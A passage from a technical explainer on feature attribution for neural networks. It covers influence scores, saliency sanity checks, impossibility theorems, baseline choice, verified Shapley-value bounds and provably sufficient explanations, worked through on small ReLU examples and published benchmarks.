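We can slice g just before its two ReLUs, where the hidden values are x − y and y. If P is uniform over the box, the first has an influence of 15/16, because its ReLU is on in that share of the box, and the second has an influence of 1. The input y enters the first with weight −1 and the second with weight +1, so its influence is −15/16 + 1 = 1/16. The slice shows that y's influence is small because two large effects nearly cancel.

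Leino and colleagues tested the method on VGG16, an image classifier. For a given class, they kept the most influential neurons in a layer of 4,096 and switched off the rest. The share of chainsaw images that the network recognised rose from 14% to 71%, but only to 21% when they chose the most active neurons instead. For pelicans, the share rose from 65% to 95% using influence and to 79% using activity, and none of these versions raised false alarms. They chose the number of neurons that gave the best recognition rate, which may inflate the results, but they did this for both methods. Influence therefore identified the neurons that mattered for a class better than activity did.

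The table compares the scores. The last two columns refer to g at (6, 5), except in the bottom row, which covers the whole box.

| Score | What varies | Compared with | What is averaged | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | one input, very slightly | nothing | nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | one input, very slightly | zero | nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | all inputs together, along a line | chosen baseline | gradients on the line | 2 | 0 |
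| Shapley value | one input after another | chosen baseline or random data | changes over all orders | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| QII | one input or a set | random values from the data | outputs after replacement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Distributional influence | one input or neuron, very slightly | nothing | gradients over a distribution | 15/16 | 1/16 |

### Do the scores reflect what the network learned?

For images, researchers often display the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest scores. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise the images and could learn nothing general about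 the classes.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, gave almost the same map no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without any training.

The signs of the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the maps still looked like the original image, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. This is partly because gradient times input multiplies by the input, and Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input's difference from a baseline. A black pixel therefore scores zero under gradient times input, and under Integrated Gradients with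 a black baseline, whatever the network's weights are. A person judging these maps by eye could easily mistake a random network's map for an explanation.

Later work partly defends the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's outcome depends on the images. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a network with random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. The test counts a changed map as a pass, so this noise may help a method pass. Passing shows only that a score responds to the weights, which a misleading score can also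 do.

### The impossibility theorems

Influence scores can be no better than guessing at predicting whether a small change in an input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for scores that always add up to the output's change from its baseline value and satisfy a form of linearity. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular version of the Shapley value, both meet these conditions.

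A network with one input t is enough to see the idea. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 2, and consider three functions:

- t/2, which is rising at 2;
- 1 − ReLU(1 − t), which is flat at 2;
- a function that equals 2t up to t = 1 and 3 − t afterwards, so it is falling at 2.

All three functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Each has only one input, so that input's score must be 1 in every case, and the score doesn't show which way the output is moving. If a network with more inputs is a sum of functions of one input each, linearity requires that every input get the score it would get from its own function. The same construction then works for any input of a larger network.

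Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test that uses only the score. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects an effect, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no effect, each for the worst network in the class. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves equality. The theorem assumes a class of networks whose outputs can vary freely between the input and the baseline, as those of moderately sized ReLU networks can.

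This is a worst-case result, and training might produce networks for which the scores work better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether the scores predicted which way the output would change and which features had a large effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but on images every method performed about as well as guessing.

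The gradient always distinguishes a sensitive input from an insensitive one within a small enough neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood may be too small to be useful.

Leino and colleagues had already distinguished attribution, which divides up an output, from influence, which measures how sensitive the output is. They saw no reason why influence scores should add up to anything. On this view, the theorems refute a common interpretation of the results of Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, but not the use of these methods to divide up a change. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

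Attributions can also help people find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that in a network for predicting the activity of molecules, several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which they confirmed by examining the network because the scores alone did not establish it.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network many times near the input of interest. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and we want to detect a change of ε when one input moves by up to δ. They prove that a test using n random evaluations never gives a false alarm and detects the change with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. But this guarantee requires knowing L, a sound bound on the gradient like those in the previous section. For photographs, such bounds ran into the millions,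 and the number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to L.

### Which baseline?

The scores for g at (6, 5) also depend on where we start:

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients (x, y) | Shapley value (x, y) | Change to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), lowest corner | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| (5, 3), midpoint | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Average over all points in the box | 0.975, 0.004 | 0.865, 0.115 | 0.979 |

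With the midpoint as the baseline, y gets no credit and the two methods agree. Averaging over many baselines, as in the last row, is the usual way to make the result depend less on any one of them. The user still has to choose a distribution to draw them from. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several versions of this method, including Expected Gradients, which draws the baselines from the data.

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula for Integrated Gradients into an input's distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. If the distance is zero, the score is zero however sensitive the network is to that input. At (4, 5) with baseline (6, 5), y scores zero, although the output there changes one for one with y. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simple weather-like system with three variables.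 With the average state as the baseline, all three seemed unimportant near the centre of the system's range.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero and no recognisable content. The second condition is needed because a very slightly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", and if it were the baseline, the microscope would affect the explanation. A black image meets both conditions for many photographs, but it is less suitable when black is informative.

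A baseline can also be an advantage, because it makes explicit what the input is being compared with. A rejected loan applicant may want to know how they differ from a typical successful applicant, which a comparison with a blank form would not show. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises researchers to report the baseline with the scores. In one of its tests, changing the baseline made the scores look very different but hardly affected a standard measure of how faithful they were to the model, so we can't use such a measure to choose a baseline.

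### Starting again without the axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They consider methods whose scores add up to the change from a fixed baseline, depend linearly on the function, and are zero for inputs without any effect. For a smooth function, they prove that every such method gives

gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

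If the scores also change only gradually when the function changes, the remainder is small for nearly linear functions. Methods that seem different may then share the weaknesses of gradient times input, including its tendency to outline shapes.

The bound on the remainder depends on how sharply the function curves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the argument to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks and then reducing the smoothing. But the curvature at a kink grows without limit as the smoothing shrinks, so the bound becomes useless for an exact ReLU network. For g, multiplying the gradient at (6, 5) by the distance from (4, 1) gives 2 and 0, and the Shapley values differ from these by half a point.

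The alternative keeps only linearity and a continuity condition. It starts by setting the score each input should get for a function that is 1 inside a small box and 0 elsewhere. Any continuous function is close to a weighted sum of such functions, so its scores follow from adding up theirs with the same weights. Each score is a weighted average of the network's outputs, and choosing a method means choosing the weights in that average. For ReLU networks, the average reduces to a finite sum over the pieces on which the network is linear.

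With one natural choice of weights, the score of x is the average output when x keeps its actual value and y varies over the box. For g at (6, 5), x scores 6 and y scores 5.25. These scores aren't shares of the output and don't add up to it. An input with no effect can also have a nonzero score. In f with the altered weight, y scores −5 at every point, and we can tell that it is irrelevant only because its score never changes.

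The new framework makes the assumptions behind a score easier to see, but the user still has to choose a baseline, now by setting the weights. Taimeskhanov and Garreau take a first step towards choosing the best weights for a given purpose, but their main result on this requires a linear model whose important inputs are already known.

### Why a score can't limit the output range

The scores for g from (4, 1) to (6, 5) add up to 2. This equals the width of g's true output range only because these points are the corners where g is smallest and largest, as its gradient intervals proved.

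Three more ReLU neurons are enough to break the connection. Add this term to g:

200 × [ReLU(x − 4.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(x − 5.5)]

The new term is zero when x is below 4.5 or above 5.5, and rises to a peak of 100 at x = 5. It widens the output range from [4, 6] to [4, 105]. But the gradient at (6, 5) does not change, and neither do the Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from (4, 1), because the new term is zero at both points. The average gradient over the whole box is also unchanged, because the term's rising and falling slopes cancel.

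This spike does change QII, because randomising x now gives a much higher average output. But if the spike were equally high and only 0.001 wide, that average would rise by only 0.025. Datta and colleagues calculate that 37,000 samples give an estimate within 0.01 of the true QII with at least 95% probability. Because this guarantee is about an average, it doesn't rule out a safety property failing at a single point.

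Plain interval arithmetic gives the new network a range of [−399, 410]. This bound is very loose, but it includes the spike because interval arithmetic covers every point in the region. Proving bounds on the scores themselves also requires covering every point, and this can be done for Shapley values.

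## Can an influence score be computed with proven bounds?

With a fixed baseline, a program could compute exact Shapley values by running the network once for every subset of inputs, setting those inputs to their actual values and leaving the rest at the baseline. The network g has only four subsets, but a network with n inputs has 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 inputs and more than 10¹⁹ for 64. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. Alternatively, bound propagation can bound the output for a large group of subsets at once.

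### Why networks have no shortcut

For some models, Shapley values can be computed without enumerating every subset of inputs. In a weighted sum, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that Shapley values can also be computed in polynomial time for decision trees and for tree ensembles that predict a number.

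Neural networks can encode much harder problems. If the inputs outside the subset take random values, the scores add up to the network's output minus its average output, so anyone who can compute the scores can also compute the average. Suppose each hidden neuron checks one condition of a logical formula, and the network outputs 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With n inputs, the average output over all combinations of zeros and ones, times 2ⁿ, is the number of solutions of the formula. Counting these solutions is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly. Computer scientists think counting solutions is harder than finding out whether one exists.

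*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that for independent inputs, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the average output. Both are #P-hard even for logistic regression, which is a single sigmoid neuron. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves the same hardness for one-hidden-layer binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values.

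Using a single baseline removes the need to average, but exact Shapley values are still hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues prove this using committees whose members have different numbers of votes. If three members have 3, 3 and 1 votes and a motion needs 6, the third member never affects the result, so its Shapley value is zero. In a large committee, it is hard to tell whether a given member ever affects the result, and a sigmoid network can simulate the vote. Therefore, no algorithm can compute exact scores for all such networks in polynomial time unless P = NP.

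### What a sample can miss

The simplest estimator draws random orders of the inputs and averages each input's contributions. KernelSHAP, a popular alternative, runs the network on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs.

Suppose a network has 20 inputs and outputs 1 if all of them are on and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, every input has an influence score of 1/20. But when the inputs are switched on one at a time, only the last one changes the output. If the scores are estimated from ten random orders, a given input has a 60% chance of never being last and so getting an estimated score of zero.

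A larger sample reduces the error. If we also know how large a contribution can be, we can calculate how likely an error of a given size is, as Datta and colleagues did for QII. That guarantee is still statistical. Marzouk and colleagues note that KernelSHAP's estimates have no formal guarantees. A single run gives one number per input, with no indication of how far off it may be.

### From subsets to boxes

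Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, presented VeriSHAP, a branch-and-bound program that computes proven limits on Shapley values and tightens them until they meet. It first represents each subset as a mask, a list with a 1 for every input at its actual value and a 0 for every input at its baseline. The network then receives

mask × actual value + (1 − mask) × baseline value

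for each input. If we explain g at (6, 5) with the baseline (4, 1), this gives x = 4 + 2mₓ and y = 1 + 4mᵧ, where mₓ and mᵧ are the two mask entries.

The next step is to let each undecided mask entry take any value between 0 and 1. This turns a group of subsets into a box whose corners are the actual subsets, and bound propagation can compute bounds on the output over the whole box.

The program bounds the score of x by bounding the contribution of x, which is the output with x = 6 minus the output with x = 4. For any y in [1, 5], the first output is 6 and the second is max(4, y). CROWN's lines give the exact range of the second output, [4, 5], so the contribution lies in [1, 2]. A Shapley value is a weighted average of contributions, so the score of x also lies in [1, 2].

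Splitting the group on y leaves one subset on each side. The contribution is 2 without y and 1 with y. Each side has weight 1/2, so the score is exactly 1.5.

With more inputs, a group fixes some of them and leaves the rest open. Suppose that it fixes s inputs, of which r are at their actual values. Its total weight in the Shapley formula is

1 / [(s + 1) × C(s, r)]

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of s. Boetius and colleagues derive this with an integral, but we can also get it by counting orders. The weight is the probability that, in a random order, the r inputs come before the one we are scoring and the other s − r come after it. Of the (s + 1)! possible orders of these inputs, r!(s − r)! meet that condition, and dividing gives the formula. The open inputs don't appear in it, so the program never has to add up the weights of individual subsets, however many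 the group contains.

The lower bound on the score is the sum of each group's weight times its lower contribution bound, and the upper bound is the same sum with the upper contribution bounds. At each step, the program splits the groups with the largest weight times width of the contribution bounds. It splits them on the input with the largest smear, which is the largest possible gradient with respect to the input's mask entry times the width of that entry's interval. Every open mask entry has an interval of width 1, so the smear equals the gradient. This gradient already includes the input's distance from the baseline.

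If the missing inputs take their values from a dataset, the program bounds the output for each row and averages the bounds.

VeriSHAP can also score all inputs together by bounding the output instead of each contribution. Suppose it splits g's four subsets on x first. With x switched, the output is 6 whether or not y is switched, so that group needs no further split. With x at its baseline, the output lies in [4, 5]. This puts the score of x in [1, 2] and the score of y in [−0.5, 0.5]. Splitting the second group on y gives the exact scores, 1.5 and 0.5, from three groups instead of four subsets. Using the smear to choose the first split would lose this saving, because it would pick y, as it did when we cut the input region, and both groups would then need another split.

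### When the search can stop early

For a linear model, the program finishes without splitting. An input's contribution is the same for every subset, and linear relaxation is exact on a linear model, so the first lower and upper bounds are equal. The network f is linear between (4, 1) and (6, 5) because both neurons stay on, and the scores are 2 for x and 8 for y. Plain intervals would not finish without splitting even here, because the dependency problem widens their bounds on the contribution of x to [−14, 18].

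A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off. If a few splits produce groups in which the contribution is linear in the mask, the program doesn't need to split those groups further. In the worst case, it still has to go through every subset.

Letting the mask take fractional values can also loosen the bounds. In the version of g with a spike of height 100 at x = 5, the output for the four subsets is still 4, 5 or 6. But a mask entry of one half puts x at 5, so the output range over the mask box is [4, 105]. Boetius and colleagues measured this effect on three small tabular problems and found it marginal compared with the looseness of bound propagation.

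### How far exact scores reach

Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 × 8 grid of patches, used a black image as the baseline, and computed how much each patch contributed to the network's score for "4". A pattern was visible in the bounds after 25 seconds, and VeriSHAP had the exact values after 34 seconds and 512 rounds. Each round splits up to 4,096 groups, so it needed at most about two million splits, even though the 64 patches have more than 10¹⁹ subsets.

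The program finished so quickly because it detected that the output was constant across many subsets. The black baseline probably helped a lot, because switching a patch that is already black changes nothing. This leaves far fewer than 2⁶⁴ distinct subsets. For other runs, which used the average training image as the baseline, the researchers allowed 15 minutes on digits and two hours on colour photographs.

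The tests on tabular data are a better guide. They used small networks, typically with one to three hidden layers of 8 to 64 neurons, and filled in missing values from 100 rows of data. The table gives the median time for ten test inputs, with a limit of 600 seconds. "Within 10%" means every score is known to within plus or minus 10% of the network's output.

| Data | Inputs | Enumerating all subsets | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, exact |
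|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | out of memory | 37 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached |
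| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

Enumeration is faster while it fits in memory, which it did for up to about a million subsets. VeriSHAP extends exact scores only from 20 inputs to 25, though 25 inputs have 32 times as many subsets.

The bounds of plus or minus 10% are wide for 60 inputs. If the inputs shared the whole output equally, each would have a score of 1.7% of it, so the bounds could leave even the sign of most scores undetermined. In a separate test on one sonar recording, VeriSHAP narrowed the margin to 1.13% in 400 seconds, which is more useful.

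The running time depends on more than the number of inputs. VeriSHAP found no tight bounds for three other datasets, on hepatitis C, lung cancer and online news, even though the hepatitis C dataset has only 28 inputs. Users can recognise such cases early, because the width of the first bounds correlates strongly with the number of groups the program will need.

A larger network also doesn't necessarily take many more splits. On the mushroom data, the running time grew only in proportion to the size of the network, up to a hidden layer of 32,768 neurons. Most of these networks classified every mushroom correctly, so they probably computed similar functions. The activation function made more difference. An eight-neuron network took 25 seconds with ReLU but 670 seconds with tanh, which has no linear pieces, although bounds within 10% took 19 seconds with tanh.

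Boetius and colleagues also compared the smear with splitting inputs in a fixed order. For exact scores, the fixed order was slightly faster on three of the four problems that either method finished. This makes sense, because a program that has to visit most subsets anyway gains little from a good order. For bounds within 10%, the smear cut the time on the car data from 132 to 52 seconds, and only the smear reached this precision on the steel and sonar data. There was a similar trade-off between bounding methods. Plain intervals computed exact scores fastest, but on the sonar recording they left a margin of 28.77%, compared with 1.13% for linear relaxation.

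### Checking the estimators

Researchers can also use exact scores to check how accurate estimators are. Previously, they could do this only for networks with few inputs or for other models, such as trees.

On the mushroom, default and car data, KernelSHAP and a newer estimator called TreeMSR both ran out of memory before matching VeriSHAP's accuracy. A single estimate takes much less time than VeriSHAP, but the user has to repeat it to see how much the estimates vary. With the largest samples that fitted in memory, 100 runs of KernelSHAP took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, while VeriSHAP computed the exact answer in 25 seconds. On the default data, KernelSHAP was slightly faster, at 123 seconds against 133. A hundred runs is a demanding standard, since ten would already give a rough idea of the spread. But even a hundred runs don't prove a limit on the error, because repetition reveals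 only random variation.

The estimator LeverageSHAP, which chooses its subsets more carefully than KernelSHAP, had lower errors, as earlier tests on smaller problems had suggested. LinearMSR closely matched LeverageSHAP. TreeMSR's ranking varied by dataset, which earlier tests on tree-based models had not shown. LeverageSHAP therefore looks like a safer choice than TreeMSR for estimates on a network, although all these tests used small tabular networks.

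### Bounds on gradient-based scores

Integrated Gradients is easier to bound than the Shapley value because it depends only on the gradient along one line. For g, the line runs from (4, 1) to (6, 5). Over the whole box, the gradient interval is [0, 1] for both inputs. Multiplying it by the distance each input moves (2 and 4) gives scores in [0, 2] for x and [0, 4] for y. If we cut the line in half, x − y is never negative in the box around either half, so the gradient is 1 in x and 0 in y along the whole line, and the scores are exactly 2 and 0. We only need to cut the line along its length, however many inputs the network has.

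Most research on proven bounds for gradient-based scores studies a different question, how much the scores can change when the input changes slightly. Attackers can alter an image imperceptibly so that the gradient highlights features of their choice. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) uses gradient intervals to prove that no such attack exists within given limits. The method takes about as long as four ordinary passes through the network.

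At (6, 5), the gradient of g is 1 in x and 0 in y. If each input can move by up to 0.4, x − y stays positive, so the gradient can't change. If each can move by up to 1, both gradient intervals widen to [0, 1]. No narrower intervals would be correct, because the gradient at (5, 6) is 0 in x and 1 in y.

The method can also cover changes to the weights, which an attacker might make to hide a model's bias. If every weight in g can change by up to 5%, the gradient at (6, 5) stays within [0.90, 1.10] for x and [−0.2, 0.2] for y. To rule out an attack that aims for a particular gradient, the program finds the point in the gradient box closest to that target and checks that it is still too far away for the attack to succeed.

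For ordinarily trained networks, these intervals are usually too wide to prove anything. Wicker and colleagues therefore added the total width of the gradient intervals to the training loss. On chest X-rays, an ordinarily trained network resisted the attacks they tried, but only the network trained with the new loss had a nontrivial proven guarantee. With the new loss, accuracy fell by 3% on the X-rays and 5% on images of skin conditions. On handwritten digits, it fell by about 2% for each 0.01 increase in the change in pixel brightness allowed during training, where brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

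If the added term reaches zero, the gradient is constant and the network is linear throughout the box around each training image. This training stabilizes explanations by simplifying the network, so it can't make the explanation of an existing network more reliable. A stable score also isn't necessarily a good explanation. For example, Taimeskhanov and Garreau's method gave the irrelevant input y in the altered f a perfectly stable score of −5.

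Stability is more clearly useful when someone already knows which inputs should not matter. Ghitu and colleagues penalised an upper bound on gradient changes in irrelevant parts of images and measured the width of the gradient intervals there. On digits with a misleading cue, the average width fell from about 500 under ordinary training to 0.93. On photographs of plants, it fell from about 4,000 to 89, and accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 52.5% to 82.3%. On skin lesions, however, accuracy improved although the width rose from 0.42 to 0.90, so narrower intervals can't fully explain the accuracy gains. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the interval method to the gradients used in training, to limit the effect of tampered training data.

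Another approach averages the scores over random inputs near the actual one. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) gives a lower limit on how similar the averaged scores stay when the input changes. The researchers attacked Integrated Gradients on 200,000 digit images for each setting, and no attack pushed the similarity below this limit. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a related technique to certify individual pixels. These guarantees apply to the averaged scores, not the original ones.

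Some published bounds need assumptions that ReLU networks don't meet. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) splits the change in a score into a part from the network's changed response, which a faithful score should reflect, and a part from the scoring method's own weighting. Its bound assumes that the gradient changes gradually, but the gradient of g jumps wherever x equals y. The bound also ignores higher-order terms, so it is an approximation for small changes, not a sound bound.

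### What does an exact score settle?

Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of Shapley values and write that they don't aim to defend the axioms. Computing the values exactly can't resolve that dispute. The Shapley values of g at (6, 5) were all exact, but they changed with the baseline. More precision also wouldn't reconcile the conflicting scores that Frye and colleagues computed for one census network under different definitions.

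An input's score also depends on which output is scored. In f, y has an exact score of 8 for the steering angle but 0 for the verdict "at most 20", because the verdict never changes. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also applies to exact scores, so knowing a Shapley value precisely doesn't help predict what a small change in the input will do.

Two estimated scores may differ because of sampling or because they use different definitions of influence. Exact scores have no sampling error, so any difference between them must come from the definitions, and people can argue about which one suits their purpose. This matters most where someone might challenge a score, for example in a dispute over a rejected loan. A good estimator is probably enough for a rough picture of what a network responds to, since the choice of baseline will often affect the scores more than sampling error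 does.

The intermediate limits that VeriSHAP computes may be more informative than the final score. For x in g, the first step proved that switching x from 4 to 6 raises the output by between 1 and 2, whether or not y has also switched. This result depends on the baseline, but not on the Shapley formula's weights, which the axioms are meant to justify. Contributions can also cancel in the average. If switching an input raises the output by 1 in half of the orders and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its exact Shapley value is zero, but the limits on its contribution are −1 and 1.

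## Which inputs are enough to fix a decision?

An influence score gives every input a number, including inputs that hardly matter. Someone who wants to know why a network made a particular decision may prefer a short list of inputs that guarantee it. A set of inputs is a sufficient explanation if holding them at their actual values keeps the decision the same, however the other inputs vary in the region. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old patient who weighs 70 kg, sneezes and has a headache. If a network predicts flu for every patient with those two symptoms, whatever their age and weight, the symptoms are a sufficient explanation of the prediction.

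The set of all inputs is always sufficient, because nothing is left to vary, but it explains nothing. Researchers therefore look for small sufficient sets, called explanations. An explanation is irreducible if, after removing any one of its inputs, the rest no longer guarantee the decision. It is a smallest explanation if no other explanation has fewer inputs.

A smallest explanation is always irreducible, but an irreducible one can be larger than necessary. Suppose a network approves any loan that scores at or above a threshold, and one application scores 5 points above it. Varying inputs a, b and c can lower the score by up to 5, 2 and 2 points respectively, and these reductions add up. If we let a vary, it can use up the whole 5-point margin, so we have to hold b and c fixed. If we let b and c vary instead, they can lower the score by at most 4 points, so holding a fixed is enough. The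 sets {b, c} and {a} are both irreducible, but only {a} is smallest.

### Testing a set by bounding the output

To test whether a set of inputs is enough to fix a decision, we shrink the interval of each input in the set to its actual value, leave the other intervals unchanged, and compute any sound bound on the output over the resulting box. As in IBP training, a classifier's decision is fixed if the chosen class's score minus each other class's score has a lower bound above zero.

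Bounding the difference between two scores directly can give a tighter bound than comparing their separate ranges. If two classes had the scores 2x + 3y and x + y, like the hidden neurons in f, their ranges would be [11, 27] and [5, 11]. Comparing these ranges gives a lower bound of 11 − 11 = 0 on the difference, which isn't enough to fix the decision. But the difference simplifies to x + 2y, which is never below 6.

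For g at (6, 5), where the output is 6, we can ask which inputs guarantee that the output is at least 5:

| Inputs held | Inputs free | True output range | Is the output always at least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 6 and y = 5 | none | 6 | yes |
| x = 6 | y in [1, 5] | 6 | yes |
| y = 5 | x in [4, 6] | [5, 6] | yes |
| none | both | [4, 6] | no, it is 4 at (4, 1) |

Either input alone is enough to fix the decision, so there are two irreducible explanations, {x} and {y}, both of the smallest possible size. A program that returns {x} has therefore not shown that y is unimportant. Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient gave y a score of zero at this point because the output follows x there. But y = 5 keeps the output from falling below 5, even if x drops to 4.

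An input is relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one irreducible explanation, and necessary if it belongs to all of them. Here both inputs are relevant and neither is necessary.

We can also ask which inputs would have to change to alter the decision. For g, changing x or y alone can't bring the output below 5, but changing both can. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) explains that every sufficient explanation shares at least one input with every set of inputs that can change the decision. Otherwise, we could change the decision while holding every input in the explanation fixed.

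### Dropping inputs one at a time

The standard way to find an irreducible explanation is a deletion algorithm:

1. Start with a set S that contains every input.
2. Put the inputs in some order and take them one by one.
3. Let the current input vary, together with all the inputs already removed from S, and ask a verifier whether the decision can change.
4. If the verifier proves that it can't, remove the input from S.
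5. If the verifier finds a counterexample, leave the input in S.
6. After the last input, return S.

The algorithm calls the verifier once per input, or 784 times for an MNIST digit. One pass is enough because freeing more inputs never makes the decision easier to guarantee. An input that had to stay fixed when only a few others were free must still stay fixed after more are freed.

For g, if we try freeing x first, the verifier proves that the output stays at or above 5 with y held fixed, so we remove x from the set. When we then free y as well, the verifier finds the counterexample (4, 1), so we keep y and the result is {y}. If we try freeing y first, the result is {x}.

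With more inputs, the order can also affect the size of the result. In the loan example, trying to free a first leaves {b, c}, while trying b and c first leaves {a}. A good order starts with the inputs that have the least effect, so an influence score can help choose it. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, tried three orders on MNIST digits. The average explanation had 231 pixels when they tried pixels row by row, 176 in order of Shapley value, and 153 in order of sensitivity.

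De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use proven bounds to order the pixels. They let each pixel vary on its own, compute a lower bound on the chosen class's lead over the others, and start with the pixels that have the largest bound. On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU neurons, this order gave explanations of 287 pixels, compared with 852 for the order used in an earlier program, VeriX. Ordering by the chosen class's score alone did almost as well, with 290.

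No order of checking the inputs is known in advance to give a smallest explanation. For general networks, finding one can take exponentially many verifier calls, each of which solves a hard problem.

### From exact solvers to 230,000 neurons

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva applied this approach to neural networks in 2019. As Gomes and colleagues explain, their method writes the network as linear constraints with an on/off variable for each ReLU neuron. An exact solver then runs every test, allowing each free input to take any value in its domain. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues searched for patterns of on and off neurons instead of sets of inputs. Each pattern had to guarantee a prediction and lose that guarantee if any neuron was dropped.

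Exact solving is practical only for very small networks. Gomes and colleagues tested networks with three to eight layers of 3 to 16 neurons. On MNIST, the 2019 method took about 460 seconds per image for a network with six layers of eight neurons. Trying interval bounds before the solver reduced this to about 126 seconds without changing the explanations. Solver time over all 20 images fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so almost all the remaining time went on the interval passes and on rewriting constraints. For several smaller networks, this extra work took more time than it saved. With four layers of eight neurons, for example, the total time rose from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds.

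VeriX (Wu et al., 2023) made two changes that later methods kept. It uses a neural network verifier instead of a general solver, and it lets each free pixel vary by at most ε from its actual value. Its successor, VeriX+, tests many pixels at once and splits the group in half whenever a test fails. According to De Palma and colleagues, these methods can compute provably irreducible explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLU neurons.

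#### Merging neurons

Bassan and colleagues' 2025 method runs most tests on a smaller network. It merges neurons that behave alike in the region and adds an interval large enough to cover the error, so the merged network outputs a range that contains the original output. If the chosen class keeps the highest score in the merged network, it also does so in the original.

If the test fails, the program takes a counterexample from the merged network and runs it on the original network. If the counterexample changes the original decision, the input has to stay in the explanation. If it doesn't, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The program starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at a time. If it finishes, it returns the same explanation as the deletion algorithm would with the same input order.

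The digit network had seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, and the other two networks were convolutional. The time limits for the pixel counts were 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for traffic signs.

| Images | Pixels kept at the limit, original network | Pixels kept at the limit, with merging | Time to finish, original network | Time to finish, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
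| MNIST (784 pixels) | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,180 s |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Merging roughly halves the time. The paper also reports a much larger gain over VeriX on a network that helps an aircraft taxi, where the time fell from 8,815 to 36 seconds. But Bassan and colleagues took the VeriX time from the VeriX paper, so different verifiers and computers may account for part of the gap.

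The same paper also tested two popular methods, Anchors and SIS, which choose a set of inputs by sampling rather than by proof. Anchors took about a second or less per image and returned a sufficient set for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 images. SIS did slightly worse on all three. Samples rarely include the few combinations of pixel values that change a decision, so a proof is worth the extra time when someone will rely on the guarantee.

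#### Reusing work between tests

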